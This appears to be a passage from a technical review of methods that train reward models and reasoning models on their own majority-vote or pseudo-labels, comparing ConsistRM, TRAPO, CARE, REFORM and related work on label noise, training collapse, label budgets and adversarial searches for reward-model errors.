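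The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares the reward for each verdict with the average reward for its group of eight. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. A matching verdict gets another 0.1 if its written assessment is among those most similar to the others in the group.

These are average scores over five reward model benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
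|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Current majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current and past verdicts | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current and past verdicts, with the bonus for similar assessments | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method beat training on human labels, but the human-label runs didn't include the bonus for similar assessments. Without the bonus, pseudo-labels did slightly better than human labels for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one. This suggests the two kinds of label were about equally useful here.

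The past labels mattered most. When Liang and colleagues removed them and kept the bonus, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.4, slightly below its score before training. With the past labels included, the share of pseudo-labels that agreed with the human labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. The bonus's effect also depended on how they measured agreement. For the 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding the least similar assessments instead lowered the average on two benchmarks from 68.2 to 65.8, and rewarding confidence in individual words lowered it to about 65.4.

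ConsistRM also made the model less sensitive to the order of the two responses. When a pair counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly in both orders, the smaller model's average on the same two benchmarks rose from 59.9 to 65.2. Training on human labels raised it only to 61.3.

The formula implies that the memory makes early errors hard to correct. If every earlier label favored the first response, their average is −1, and even if all eight new verdicts favor the second response, the sum is only zero. That zero joins the memory and weakens it, so if there were only one or two earlier labels, seven of the eight verdicts in the next round are enough to flip the label. A model that starts out unanimously wrong about a pair therefore needs a complete reversal in one round and a nearly complete one in the next, and training lasts only four passes.

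Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight of the starting model's verdicts matched the human label. This may not have changed the results much, since a group of verdicts that all earn the same reward contributes almost nothing to a GRPO update. Still, a developer without labels can't tell whether unanimous verdicts are right or wrong.

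Agreement on a verdict can also hide bad reasoning. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that language models often reached the right answer to a science question by a faulty argument, so rewarding the majority answer also rewards the faulty argument. They ask the model whether each statement in its reasoning is true, average the probabilities of "true", and multiply the result by the model's confidence in its final answer. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring solutions.

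Across two models and four sets of questions, the method beat training on majority votes in six of eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The other two comparisons, both on difficult mathematics, were a tie and a loss of 0.5 points. The tests used questions with known answers, not preference pairs. The same model writes the reasoning and checks it, so a misconception could pass both stages.

### When agreement stops meaning accuracy

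A model can agree with itself without being accurate, simply by always giving the same answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested two rewards that need no answer key. One is given for matching the majority answer, and the other, self-certainty, for the model's confidence in its own output. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time, in mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

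With prolonged training, self-certainty caused performance to collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting gains only to a Qwen model with an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

Wrong labels alone don't explain these failures. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, although Llama models got worse once half were wrong. Unlike these fixed labels, majority-vote labels change as the model changes, so each mistake it learns can produce more wrong labels in the next round.

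Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed this feedback directly. They trained language models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote labels. Performance rose briefly and then fell sharply, and label accuracy was already declining before the fall. When they used the answer key to give every mislabeled problem zero weight, training stayed stable.

By contrast, the wrong labels in ConsistRM did almost no harm. Removing them changed the 8-billion-parameter model's average only from 73.5 to 73.3. They made up about a tenth of the labels late in training, and the memory kept the rest from drifting. Liang and colleagues also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, which Wang, Lu and colleagues didn't do on mathematics. Any of these differences, or a shorter run, could explain the stability.

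Better preparation can delay the collapse. Rahman and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had not learned from majority votes and trained it on 43,500 worked solutions with verified answers. It then improved under majority voting, and improved more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning that the written steps support the answer. GRAM-R2 follows a similar order, since its reward model learns to reason from outside labels before it labels anything itself.

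### Using a few known answers as a guide

Outside labels can also help a developer decide which pseudo-labels to trust. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, train a language model on a small set of mathematics problems with known answers and a larger set without them. At every pass through the data, they record the share of solutions that are correct for each labelled problem, and the share that match the majority answer for each unlabelled one. They then keep the unlabelled problems whose records are most similar to the average record of the labelled ones.

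The method compares two records by cosine similarity, which measures how alike their shapes are and ignores their overall height. Suppose the labelled problems average 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four passes. An unlabelled problem that rises the same way has a similarity of 1. One that stays at 0.9 throughout has a similarity of 0.91, and one that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 has a similarity of 0.67. The flat record could belong to an easy problem or to a confident mistake, and cosine similarity gives both the same score.

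| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply combined | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, with TRAPO | 42.6% |

A thousand problems with known answers were more useful than 45,000 without. Adding unlabelled problems helped mainly when the labelled ones were used to select them. Yang and colleagues report that training on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems gave better results on every benchmark than training on 45,000 labelled ones.

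### CARE: buying the labels that matter most

TRAPO uses the labelled problems it is given, whereas CARE, which Wang, Lu and colleagues propose, chooses which labels to obtain. CARE trains on mathematics and logic problems with checkable answers, not on preferences, so its results apply only indirectly to reward models.

The method centers on the corrective advantage gap, which measures how far a majority-vote label would distort training. The model answers a problem eight times. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The gap is the distance between the eight advantages under the majority-vote label and the eight under the correct label.

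In the researchers' example, the problem is to find how many games a player called Ted lost. Two of the eight answers are 3, which becomes the pseudo-label, and one is 6, the correct answer.

| | The two answers of 3 | The answer of 6 | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with the majority-vote label | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Advantage with the correct label | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Difference | 2.11 | −3.22 | −0.20 |

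Squaring the eight differences, adding them up and taking the square root gives a gap of 4.41. The same calculation for other invented groups of eight shows which mistakes count as serious:

| Answers that match the wrong majority | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is largest when every answer outside the wrong majority is correct, because training then suppresses all the correct answers. A theorem in the paper relates the gap to the angle between the two training directions. In the simplest case, where the individual answers would push the model's weights in unrelated directions and with equal force, the cosine of that angle is 1 − gap²/16. For the problem about Ted the cosine is −0.22, so the wrong label pushes the weights slightly backwards. At a gap of 5.66 the cosine is −1, and the wrong label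 pushes them in exactly the opposite direction.

Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so CARE has to estimate it before buying a label. Two small neural networks make the estimates from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the way the votes are spread. They keep learning from each label the developer buys. Each batch of 64 problems then splits into three groups, with these approximate sizes for the larger Qwen models:

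- **Keep (16 problems).** The first network considers these majority-vote labels the most reliable. The model trains on them, with less weight where the network is less sure.
- **Buy (13 problems).** The second network expects the largest gaps among the remaining problems. These use up the labelling budget of 20%.
- **Drop (35 problems).** The model doesn't train on the rest.

The tables give average accuracy, first on six mathematics benchmarks and then on logic puzzles in which some speakers always lie. The methods in the four rows between majority votes and CARE also obtain outside labels for 20% of the problems but use majority votes for the other 80%.

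| Mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| Labels for random problems | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| Labels where answers vary most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| Labels where answers are least probable | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| Labels where the true gap is largest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
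| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| All outside labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

| Logic puzzles | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Majority votes only | 3.6 | 26.3 | 9.4 | 24.4 |
| Labels for random problems | 6.4 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 22.9 |
| Labels where answers vary most | 4.1 | 12.8 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| Labels where answers are least probable | 3.6 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
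| Labels where the true gap is largest | 14.7 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 34.3 |
| CARE | 21.0 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 40.0 |
| All outside labels | 20.9 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 41.3 |

On mathematics, getting labels for a random fifth of the problems barely helped when the model still trained on majority votes for the rest. Getting labels for the problems where the model's answers varied most, which is the standard form of uncertainty sampling, did worse than random choice for three of the four models. On the logic puzzles, it did worse for two models and better for two.

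CARE also beat the method that used the answer key to choose problems by their true gap, probably because CARE drops doubtful problems, while the other method trains on them with majority-vote labels. Wang and colleagues confirmed that dropping helps by training the competing methods only on the labels each had requested. All of them improved on mathematics, and CARE then beat most of them instead of all. A good part of CARE's advantage in the tables therefore comes from discarding bad labels rather than from choosing which labels to request.

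CARE performed worse when the researchers replaced its second network with random selection, and also when they removed the pseudo-labels it normally keeps. For the smallest Qwen model, CARE with a 40% budget matched full labelling. The extra networks increased training time by about 8% compared with random selection.

### What changes when there are only two answers

A preference pair allows only two verdicts, so if the majority is wrong, every dissenting vote is right. With eight votes, the corrective advantage gap is then 5.66 for any wrong majority from 5–3 to 7–1, and zero for any correct majority. The gap no longer varies between these mistakes, so its expected value depends only on how likely the majority is to be wrong. This agrees with the b − a rule, under which the value of a correct label also depends on the model's chance of error.

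A developer adapting CARE to preferences could therefore leave out the second network and buy labels for the pairs the first network rates least reliable. The first network has an advantage over plain confidence because it learns from outside labels. If its training data includes enough cases where the model confidently picked a long, wrong response, it can learn to rate similar picks as unreliable.

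After a short warm-up, CARE buys labels only for problems the first network is uncertain about. A group of confident mistakes that the network classifies as reliable would therefore go straight into training, and no outside label would reveal them. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs from the "keep" group would correct this.

When all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, the gap is zero, because GRPO can't learn from identical verdicts whatever the label. This is a limit of the training method and doesn't mean the mistake is harmless. A reward model that learns from scores would get its largest update from an outside label on such a pair.

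### Dividing preference labels between people and the model

SURF, a 2022 method for teaching simulated robots from preferences, sends uncertain pairs of short clips of the robot's behavior to an outside labeller for comparison. The developer can find these pairs by looking for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. The reward model labels other pairs itself if its confidence passes a strict threshold. SURF also trains on randomly cropped clips, which serve the same purpose as distorted photographs in image classification. In the main experiments, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human labeller, so the tests provide little evidence about pairs on which people disagree.

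The overconfident model from the earlier calibration example shows both the benefit of this division and what it misses. Its picks were right 58%, 70% and 80% of the time at its three levels of confidence. Suppose a developer can afford 200 labels from people who are right 90% of the time.

| Where the 200 labels go | Expected reduction in wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Pairs at 0.60 | 64 |
| Pairs at 0.80 | 40 |
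| Pairs at 0.95 | 20 |
| Random pairs | 44 |

Paying people to label the least confident pairs corrects the most labels for the money. But if the model labels every pair with a confidence of 0.80 or above, all 150 of its mistakes in those groups stay in the training data. These mistakes may also do more harm than the ones people corrected, because errors that pass a filter together often share a cause, such as a preference for longer responses.

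Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, uses human labels mainly to guide further labelling rather than to correct individual pairs. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs, far too many for people to check. Liang and colleagues describe the data as curated by language models with guidance from initial human annotations. The developers also used a reward model's failures on the human-checked pairs to find similar pairs for further labelling. They included failures regardless of the model's confidence, so this approach can find confident errors if the human-checked set contains an example.

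Another option is to use the prompt to decide whether a human or an AI should label the pair. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) trained a system to do this and found that a mixture of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The choice depends on where people are more accurate than the AI labeller, which is close to the b − a rule.

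### Finding the errors the model is confident about

Checking a random sample of the pairs that pass the filter finds common errors quickly. If 2% of the passed labels share a particular mistake, a sample of 300 pairs checked against outside labels will contain about six examples, and the chance of missing the mistake is only 0.2%. If the mistake affects 0.2% of the passed labels, the chance of missing it is 55%, so finding rare confident errors requires a more directed search.

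One approach is to construct pairs that the reward model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues had already made pairs with known labels by asking a language model for a good response and a bad one, but most of those pairs were easy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to make them hard. Their method, REFORM, looks for two kinds of failure:

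- **Good responses with low scores.** A language model trained to write preferred responses proposes the likeliest next words. At each step, the search picks a word that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent.
- **Bad responses with high scores.** A second language model, trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, proposes the words. The search picks those that raise the score.

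The choice of language model determines the label, so nobody has to judge the response. The method keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it against the original response it is paired with. Every kept pair therefore has a loss above log 2, and the reward model may be highly confident in the wrong ranking. The second search could produce a response much like the long, false answer about the brain.

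REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. The reward model ranks these pairs correctly and with the most confidence, so hard-example mining would leave them out. Pathmanathan and Huang chose them because earlier work found that low-loss pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The original pairs produce almost no gradient, but their altered versions produce a large one.

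REFORM was tested on two harmlessness datasets, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked whether the "good" responses were still good and the "bad" ones still bad. REFORM found more valid failures among good responses than did random edits or prompting a language model to vary particular attributes. For bad responses, the simpler methods also worked, and REFORM covered fewer cases.

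Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward model on the original data plus the failures. To test it, they lengthened responses, capitalised harmful phrases, repeated harmful phrases, and misspelled harmful words. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy under these changes than an ordinary reward model, and it kept its accuracy on unaltered pairs. The search for failures hadn't targeted any of the four changes specifically, so the model seems to have done more than memorise the failures it was trained on.

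The label is the weak point, because a search that pushes a good response toward a low score may succeed by making the response worse, in which case the low score is correct. Pathmanathan and Huang used the generated pairs without human checks, but suggest that people could label them in a further round. That would be a good use of a small budget, since each pair either shows a confident error by the reward model or contains a response that has lost its intended quality.

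*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement between reward models to decide which response in a pair is worse. It searches for responses that one reward model scores above an ordinary response but that have high uncertainty, measured using two reward models. It assumes that such responses are unusual and probably poor, so it labels the ordinary response as the winner. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and retrains the model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

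That result shows that the model had become resistant to this search, which can't find errors that both reward models share. REFORM doesn't have this limitation, because its labels don't depend on a second reward model. But its two language models learn from the same preference data as the reward model, so they could pick up any bias in that data.

Adversarial pairs can also improve the chatbot that a reward model trains. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained reward models in reinforcement learning with two Llama chatbots. With the adversarially trained reward models, the chatbots drifted less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further, and it raised the reward model's loss on ordinary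 validation pairs above the level without adversarial training.
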